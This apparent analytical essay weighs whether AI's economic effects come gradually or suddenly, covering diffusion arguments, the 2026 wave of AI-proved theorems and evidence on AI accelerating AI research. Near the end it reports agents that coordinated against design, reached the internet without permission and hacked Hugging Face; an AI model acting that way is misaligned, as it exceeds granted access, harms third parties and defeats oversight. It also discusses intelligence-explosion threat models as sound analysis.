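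Workers' share of America's national income is equally hard to interpret. AI could reduce the share by replacing workers or by bringing large profits to companies that employ few people. But the share has drifted down since about 1970, and economists also blame trade, weaker unions and the growing power of large firms. The share can also fall while wages rise, if profits rise faster. To attribute any of the decline to AI, researchers would have to show that the share fell more in industries that use AI heavily than in similar ones that don't.

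### The diffusion argument, link by link

Narayanan and Kapoor expect gaps like these. Their argument, from the 2025 essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website and Narayanan's later slides, has four premises:

1. **Invention.** Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models, and benchmarks measure what these can do. A better method helps nobody until someone builds it into a product.
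2. **Innovation.** Companies build products that people can rely on. Narayanan argues that AI has largely used up what it can learn from the internet and must now learn by doing. Developers therefore have to put a product into use to find its faults, as they did over decades with self-driving cars.
3. **Adoption.** People and firms decide to use the product and learn how. They do this at human speed, however fast the product improves.
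4. **Organisational adaptation.** Firms change jobs and business models, and governments and professions change laws and norms. Only after this do large effects appear in economic statistics.

Jotwell uses legal work to illustrate the chain from invention to diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a research tool that uses it is an innovation, and the tool's widespread adoption by law firms is diffusion. A large effect requires all three, so a leap in invention cannot transform society by itself.

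Five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated its thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They stressed that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, which gives society many chances to intervene. This would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the software. They call the thesis a very weak claim and note that many readers find it almost tautological.

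That defence makes the argument safer but less informative. Critics dispute the forecast that the whole chain takes decades, but hardly anyone denies that a model must be put to use before it changes the economy. The four premises don't imply the forecast, because they don't specify how long any link must take. The company in He and colleagues' study adopted AI and substantially reorganised its code review within a year. American factories needed about 30 years for a comparable change, partly because they had to wait for new buildings. The company's experience shows that the fourth link can be short, although a company with young code and an unlimited AI budget doesn't represent the whole economy.

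In their November 2026 essay with Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues treat bottlenecks as problems to work on. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They think the analysis should start with such bottlenecks, and they ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and how regulators would have to change. In the formula's terms, they want to raise *s*. Their four theses don't give the delay in years, which would be hard to estimate because it depends partly on whether such reforms succeed. Their programme also puts great weight on society's resilience to harm.

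The same essay describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. If that is right, programming is a poor guide to how AI will affect other work. Programmers can test new code in seconds, whereas a school may need years to find out whether a new way of teaching works. Other professions could therefore lag well behind programming even if they bought the same tools now.

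### Fast uptake, heavy spending and slow averages

People who expect faster change point first to how quickly individuals have adopted AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and three years later about four in ten people were using generative AI for work. Cars took three decades to go from a few thousand to one for every five Americans. But chatbots run on phones and computers that people already own, while drivers had to buy cars and wait for roads. In this way, chatbots resemble electric motors connected to old line shafts, which also spread quickly at first. The speed of consumer adoption is good evidence that the third link can be short, but it provides very little evidence about the fourth.

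Revenue is harder to dismiss, because firms don't usually keep paying for something useless. In Ramp's index, the share of firms paying for AI has risen steadily since early 2023. The share paying Anthropic began to grow much faster in early 2026, and the St. Louis Fed reports that more firms now pay Anthropic than any other provider in the index.

Spending on AI can still rise much faster than what it produces. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about 20 times as much, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times, so AI fees per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company may have found this worthwhile, since even $856 is a small part of a programmer's monthly salary. But an AI supplier's revenue is a cost to its customers, and it reflects what they are willing to pay, including to experiment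 and to keep up with competitors.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it in data centres for AI. This investment is already an economic effect of AI, and it did not require the rest of the economy to reorganise first. It counts against any version of the transition account in which nothing large happens early. It is weaker evidence about later effects, because it reflects what a few companies expect. Many investors in British railways in the 1840s lost money even though they were right that railways would change the country. Data centres also ease only one bottleneck, the supply of computing power, and do not shorten clinical trials or planning disputes.

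Supporters of the event account can also answer that economy-wide averages are slow to show sudden change. The main Census figure gives a café the same weight as a bank, and annual productivity growth combines software firms with hairdressers. If an industry that makes up 1% of the economy doubled its output per hour, the national figure would rise by only about 1%. Surveys covering the previous three years, such as Yotzov and colleagues', provide little evidence about agents that became good only in late 2025.

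This is a fair objection to using national averages as proof that nothing is happening, but it is less persuasive for software, where a single event should show up early. The first widely used coding agent came out in February 2025, and within about 14 months developers were publishing at least twice as many new iPhone apps. Output rose soon after capability improved, but people's use of the new apps did not rise with it. AI companies, which write software mainly for themselves, may be further along, and other firms' internal software could also be improving without appearing in app store data. Researchers would need data from inside many more companies to find out.

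## Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the strongest recent case of sudden change across a whole field. In the second half of 2026, AI systems and people working with them solved famous open problems far faster than mathematicians ever had. Conferences began to rewrite their rules within weeks. Programmers had also raised their output quickly, but their extra apps found few users. A theorem doesn't need users in the same way, since it is finished once it is proved.

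### Thirty-two problems in six months

Damon Binder studies AI risk at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Binder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

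If all 100 problems were open six months earlier, their half-life at this pace is about 11 months. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, put the historical half-life at about 100 years. At that rate, about two of 100 open problems would be solved in three years. The 11-month figure is a poor forecast because the remaining problems are probably harder.

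Counting mentions measures how much attention a problem gets, which is only loosely related to its importance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models judge which of two matters more. The burst also shows up in this ranking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. They included proofs for 90 of the ProofAtlas 500, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

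*Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) reports that 95 of the problems in Binder's top 300 were solved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI. Counterexamples can be easier to find than proofs that something always holds, but they made up only about a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### Two proofs and what people contributed

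The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √*x*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the formula's error there to about 1.1 million.

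On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). It is unclear how far Claude would have got without Alpöge's early guidance.

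The human contribution to the Navier–Stokes result is in dispute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result in November, a blow-up with no outside force, on the same day as the Riemann proof.

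### Why the usual delays were absent

Mathematicians can take years to check a long proof. Lean breaks it into steps small enough for a short program, called a kernel, to test against the rules of logic. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to follow the argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged the first checks of the Riemann proof in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 files had compiled by late afternoon on the day of release, and a separately written kernel accepted the full proof less than three hours later. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so AI sped up this stage as well.

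The next day, volunteers certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but experts had already vetted the wording for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Checking the statement takes more work for less famous problems. Of OpenAI's October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but Leech and colleagues noted that four days later nobody had yet compared the formal statements with the original problems.

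OpenAI also didn't need to build anything physical to attempt more problems, unlike Waymo, which needs more cars to expand. It could use more time on computers it already had. Finding the ten results it announced in August took about $2,000 of computing at its public prices, according to a statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. For October, Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 per result.

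Mathematicians also need no permission to attempt a problem. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, and anyone can set an AI agent to work on one and have a proof checker check the answer. To test an equally good idea, a medical researcher would need patients and approval from an ethics committee and a regulator. In the bottleneck formula, *s* was close to 1 for producing certified theorems, because AI and software could speed up nearly every step from the question to the checked answer.

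### Did ability itself jump?

A burst of solutions can come from steady progress. Suppose that each of 100 open problems has a difficulty score, and that AI solves a problem as soon as its ability reaches that score. The scores follow a bell curve centred on 100 with standard deviation σ. At ability *A*, the number solved is:

100 × Φ((*A* − 100)/σ)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its centre. Ability starts at 88.5 and rises by 5 points every half-year. The table compares problems of similar difficulty (σ = 3) with problems of widely varying difficulty (σ = 15).

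| Half-year | Ability at the end | New solutions, similar difficulty | New solutions, varied difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 29 | 13 |
| 3 | 103.5 | 57 | 13 |
| 4 | 108.5 | 12 | 12 |

Ability grows at the same rate in both columns, but solutions to the clustered problems go from 2 to 29 in six months. Famous open problems could well be clustered. Mathematicians have already solved the ones they can, so the remaining problems start just beyond the ability of the best specialists, and an AI that passes this level can suddenly solve many of them. The number of solutions also depends on effort. A company that tries 4,000 problems at once will announce hundreds of results even if it solves only 9% of them.

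Measured ability has risen steeply, but the trend shows no clear break. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* notes that high-school mathematics still challenged AI in mid-2024, and that by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems designed for top human experts. Litt's *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) starts a year earlier, when AI could not reliably add two numbers. In August 2026, Understanding AI reported that AI had solved 3 of the 50 open problems in Epoch AI's benchmark, mostly less interesting ones, and guessed that OpenAI's newest model solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried. In October the rate was 9%, or 6% counting only full solutions. These figures come from different sets of problems, so nobody can plot them on one curve, and a modest jump between two of them could go unnoticed.

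Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many mathematicians called the summer's results a "phase transition" in what the models could do. The Riemann proof is also hard to fit into the clustered example. If problems were as hard for AI as they are for people, the Riemann hypothesis should have remained unsolved much longer than the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, points out in a post that Mowshowitz reprints that one week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035. He adds that people had named this problem in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI, and he fears that the same methods will work on AI research.

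Two possible reasons are that AI finds different problems hard and that its ability rose faster in the autumn than before. Future results could help distinguish these explanations from simple clustering. If clustering is the explanation, solutions should become rarer once AI has worked through the cluster, as in the table's last row. For now, the evidence favours very fast but fairly continuous improvement that passed the level of the best specialists in 2026. That is enough to produce a sudden effect, so a smooth capability curve would not be enough to defend the transition account here.

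### Conferences, hiring and credit

The change first affected the conferences where theoretical computer scientists publish. STOC, one of the most prestigious, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027, its public list shows 1,665, or about 17 for each of the 99 members of its programme committee. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new limits.

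STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them. The committee worries that authors who do this will be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. Under the new rules, nobody may submit more than five papers, and every paper is public and carries its authors' names. STOC's call for papers adds that authors must be human and disclose any substantial use of AI. Reviewers may also use AI, with the authors' consent.

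Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. The video is a simple but imperfect test of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script, and a shy or inexperienced speaker may give a poor talk about a proof they understand. If all the videos are submitted, they will total at least 555 hours, and reviewers don't have to watch them. The committee calls the rules experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

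Other institutions are moving more slowly. FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, discussed changes at a meeting in November and is still collecting opinions through the non-binding *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026), which is open until 4 January 2027. Leading journals often take a year or more to referee a long paper, so few of the autumn's results can have completed that process.

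Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. The cut-off implies that older papers are better evidence of ability. This favors established researchers over students starting a doctorate now, who will have no older papers.

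Disputes over credit go well beyond Navier–Stokes. In October, Caltech was preparing a "Mathathon", where participants would prompt AI to solve research problems using $2 million of credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. Opponents wrote in the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) that AI companies take the prestige of new theorems, harm the careers of people close to proving the same results, and leave mathematicians to check and explain the proofs without pay. Lean reduces the work of checking only when a result comes with a formal proof, and it doesn't reduce the work of explaining. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt. Mathematicians have no settled custom for crediting such work.

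### Understanding takes longer than proof

Finding and checking proofs changed within months, but people still learn new mathematics at roughly the same speed as before. Two days after the Riemann proof came out, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 265-page draft guide to it, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), written with the help of three AI systems. The draft reduces the argument to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright. By then, computers had confirmed every step of the original proof. A second version of the proof, released on 25 November, has 76,000 lines instead of 17 million, which should make it easier to learn.

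How much this matters depends on what mathematics is for. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens by quoting the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis describes a theorem of his own whose short proof became easy only after he had found the right preliminary ideas. Mathematicians give most of the credit for the theorem, although most of the thought went into the ideas. On this view, AI has upset how the profession hands out rewards more than it has changed what the profession produces.

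Experts can learn from AI proofs. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised within days that OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems used one of his favourite techniques. Most of the 372 results, however, still need to be read.

Effects outside mathematics have barely begun. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, but the speedup is far too small to make the method worth deploying. Aaronson expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people understand them, unless people leave the work of understanding to AI too. Under the Clay Institute's rules, a solution must be published and then stand for two years before the Institute can award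 the million dollars.

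## AI research carried out by AI

When AI improves AI, the better system can help with the next improvement. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this loop, so automated AI research is the best candidate for a single decisive threshold. By late 2026, AI was doing a large part of the research at some leading companies. People disagree about whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating.

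People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a July note, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, points out that some people use it for any help AI gives to its own development. Others use it only when that help makes progress accelerate, or only when AI does the research without people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prefer the term "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if a company adds no researchers or computing power. The view that transformative AI will arrive as a single event requires this stronger form of self-improvement.

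### A model of the loop

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. If *A* doubles, the same model takes half as much computing. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. In a standard model from the economics of innovation, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to:

L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

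If AI does all the research, better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same computers. If *L* therefore rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). With λ = 1, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last if β = 0.8, and 19% more if β = 1.25.

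Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on one measure fell about 700-fold by 2026. This means *A* doubled roughly every nine months. The table starts from this pace and keeps λ at 1.

| | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5 months | 9 months | 18 months |
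| Tenth doubling | 2.6 months | 9 months | 43 months |
| All ten (about 1,000-fold) | 4.3 years | 7.5 years | 18.5 years |

With β = 0.8, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into less than six years. Software can't improve without limit, so the model must fail before then, but software could improve a great deal first.

The condition λ > β is a sharp mathematical threshold, but a company could cross it without noticing. If λ exceeded β by only 0.02, each doubling would take about 1% less time than the one before. The event account therefore holds only if λ exceeds β by a wide margin or the loop strengthens quickly.

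The loop could strengthen quickly as AI takes over the last human tasks. While people still do part of the research, *L* rises more slowly than *A*. If *L* rises as *A*^φ, with φ below 1, progress accelerates only when φλ is greater than β. Automating the last few tasks could raise φ abruptly, for the same reason that most of the gain in the bottleneck formula comes near complete automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the long-run value of φ as the smaller of two rates: how fast better software adds to effective computing power, and how fast the shrinking set of human-only tasks stops holding research back.

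### Computing power as a second input

Researchers have to test their ideas, which in AI usually means training models. Let *E* be the computing power available for experiments, and let research effort be *L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has used these exponents, and Tadepalli (2026) adopts them in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

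If *E* stays fixed while *L* rises in proportion to *A*, effort rises only as *A*^0.55. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(−0.25). The loop in the table's first column then behaves like the one in the last column, and each doubling of *A* takes 19% longer than the previous one, instead of 13% less time.

In that version, adding labour always helps a little. A stricter version applies the bottleneck formula, with experiments as the half of the work that doesn't speed up. If *E* stays fixed, no amount of labour can more than double research effort, so a laboratory with a million brilliant AI researchers would spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

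*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. Its two specifications give opposite answers. In the basic one, labour replaces computing power easily. The other assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and there extra labour is of little use without extra computing power.

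How fast AI can advance AI research depends heavily on how much can be learned from small experiments. Researchers already extrapolate from small models to large ones, but some ideas work at a small scale and fail at a large one. AI could find better ways to extrapolate, which would make small experiments more informative. A company can also buy more chips to run larger experiments, but progress would then depend partly on chip factories and power stations, which take years to build.

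### Estimates of the loop's strength

Researchers often combine the two exponents into one number, *r* = λ/β. A fully automated loop accelerates when *r* is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

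That calculation assumes that software can still improve a great deal. With λ = 1 and *r* = 1.9, software must become about 130 times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast. With *r* = 1.2, it must become a million times as efficient, far beyond the 700-fold gain of the past seven years. If computing power is fixed, *r* also has to be higher for the loop to accelerate. With Greenblatt's exponents, it has to exceed about 1.8, which is near the top of the historical range.

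Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They estimate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, while self-sustaining acceleration would require a roughly fourfold increase.

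If the estimate is right, the loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate a rough calculation and add that the return per point has been rising.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, the computing power used to train models, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team saw test scores for unreleased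 models but did not ask to try them.

METR compared the pace of improvement on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index before and after October 2025:

| Measure | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

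The main result amounts to nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks produce the wider range in the second row, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

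According to Bot Mutiny, the lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 could still be a good estimate for Anthropic. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly before late 2025.

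Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that somebody looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic released its Mythos model, with the old pace before and after it. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting change of pace look more likely. Outsiders who follow product launches could therefore miss an acceleration for months.

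Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up, which is plausible, and METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. METR's assessment is still much better evidence than a company's own announcement, but the public has to trust METR's judgement of data that Anthropic chose to share.

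### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. This figure is a subjective judgement, though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute with some confidence. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that AI made it worthwhile to try experiments that people used to skip because each took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

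Doubling a company's progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If the growth of training compute has not sped up, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments has not sped up either, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
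3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by now may be about ten times.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both figures are rough. METR gave the polls little weight. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. People also tend to notice the tasks that AI speeds up more than the time they still spend waiting.

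The estimate surprised many specialists. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered what it would mean if AI were as useful as having every technical employee work at four times normal speed, including in meetings and when thinking. It judged this very unlikely at the time.

Tadepalli disputes the 80% more directly. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling the pace of software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power for experiments is fixed, but only twice as much if that computing power also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that counting the extra computing power separately brings AI's share below 50%.

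METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this objection, because experiments use computing power that never goes into a finished model. Tadepalli's accounting is the better guide to whether software alone could cause an explosion, because a loop that needs more chips in each cycle doesn't sustain itself. For explaining the past year, though, it is reasonable to credit AI with the effect of the extra chips as well, since the company bought them to make use of AI's work.

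### What the companies report

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

On the logistic curve, a rise from 1% to 26% in five months gives *a* = 8.5 a year, about 20 times the rate at which electric trams replaced horse trams. At that rate, the share would go from 10% to 90% in about six months. A forecast from two points is unreliable, especially when one is so small. If the first figure had been 2%, *a* would be 6.8. AI also tends to take over the easiest tasks first, so the share could fall behind the curve well before it reaches 90%. Even so, no other replacement in these cases has been nearly this fast.

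Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. Tom's Hardware describes a test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. This task suits AI especially well because speed is easy to measure.

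OpenAI reports that practically every part of the company uses AI, and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure its future models. Google gives a similar account of its own technical work. Neither statement contains an estimate of how much faster research has become.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

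AI wrote most of the code at both DeepMind and Anthropic, so the share of AI-written code can't explain why Anthropic found a speed-up and DeepMind did not. Anthropic may have automated more of the work around the code, such as running experiments and interpreting them. The companies also use different indexes, and each could miss a change that the other would show. DeepMind's position may already be shifting. The News International reported that a DeepMind executive, in an interview published on 29 November, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. An interview is weaker evidence than an index, but this one concerned a later period.

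### Research without a quick check

Most figures for faster progress come from tasks with clear answers. AI companies train models on such tasks by letting them try many solutions and rewarding the ones that work. But much of research requires someone to decide which question is worth months of work, and nobody may know for a long time whether the choice was good.

METR tested some of the abilities relevant to AI research in its November capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title describes them as both rapidly improving and increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tests. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical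 arguments. On tasks with checkable answers, however, some abilities were still growing exponentially.

Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is a serious sign of a bottleneck. The second is less relevant because few people train models by grading philosophy. Vague instructions alone do not seem to be the obstacle. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Coding tasks still produce a program that someone can run, even when the instructions are vague.

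Cunningham and colleagues apply the distinction between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities to AI research done by AI. AI could become much better at optimising AI software, and so speed up its own improvement, without becoming much better at other work in the economy. It could also excel at only some kinds of software improvement, in which case the feedback loop would stall. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, and a shortage of good research judgement could become obvious only after AI has removed the other delays.

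### Will AI research follow mathematics?

The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares mathematics and AI development in his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The comparison is natural after the wave of mathematical proofs in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect the same in AI research. The work is mostly digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies know their own methods better than anyone else's. Once AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They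 write, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

A computer can check a proof quickly, but a new training method has to work on a large model before anyone can rely on it. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait for improvements by training an existing model further. AI research will probably speed up less abruptly than mathematics did, but it will keep speeding up for longer because each gain can help with the next.

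Another objection is that better minds may be much harder to design. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam made this case in 2014 with a calculation. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a mind only 70% as intelligent as itself, because the square root of 2 is about 70% of 2. In the growth model, β would then be too high for the loop to accelerate.

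Naam's calculation treats each design as a fresh start, whereas researchers build on earlier software and keep every improvement. The estimates of *r* above 1 are also some evidence against his argument. But they come from a period when people did the research, and nobody can yet measure how quickly ideas would run out if millions of AI researchers were looking for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the consequences of self-improving AI more than the mechanism, because they think adoption and reorganisation would still delay its effects. Chan and colleagues partly agree, writing that even superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

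The argument is weaker for harms that begin inside an AI company, since they don't require customers to adopt anything first. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately on security tests, coordinated, reached the internet without permission and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call internal use a form of deployment, but it leaves the public very little time to intervene.

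### What would show a threshold, and what would show a ramp

A year of progress at 1.9 times the old pace is compatible with very different futures. The next table compares three, with progress measured in years at the old pace.

| Pattern | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Steady but faster pace | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Pace rises 1.9-fold every year | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 |

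METR's data from unreleased models count against a one-off jump, but one year of data isn't enough to tell whether the pace of progress is faster but steady or still rising. A steady faster pace would be a ramp, bringing strong AI sooner without runaway progress. A pace that kept rising would look like the start of an explosion, but only if AI, rather than more staff and chips, caused the extra speed.

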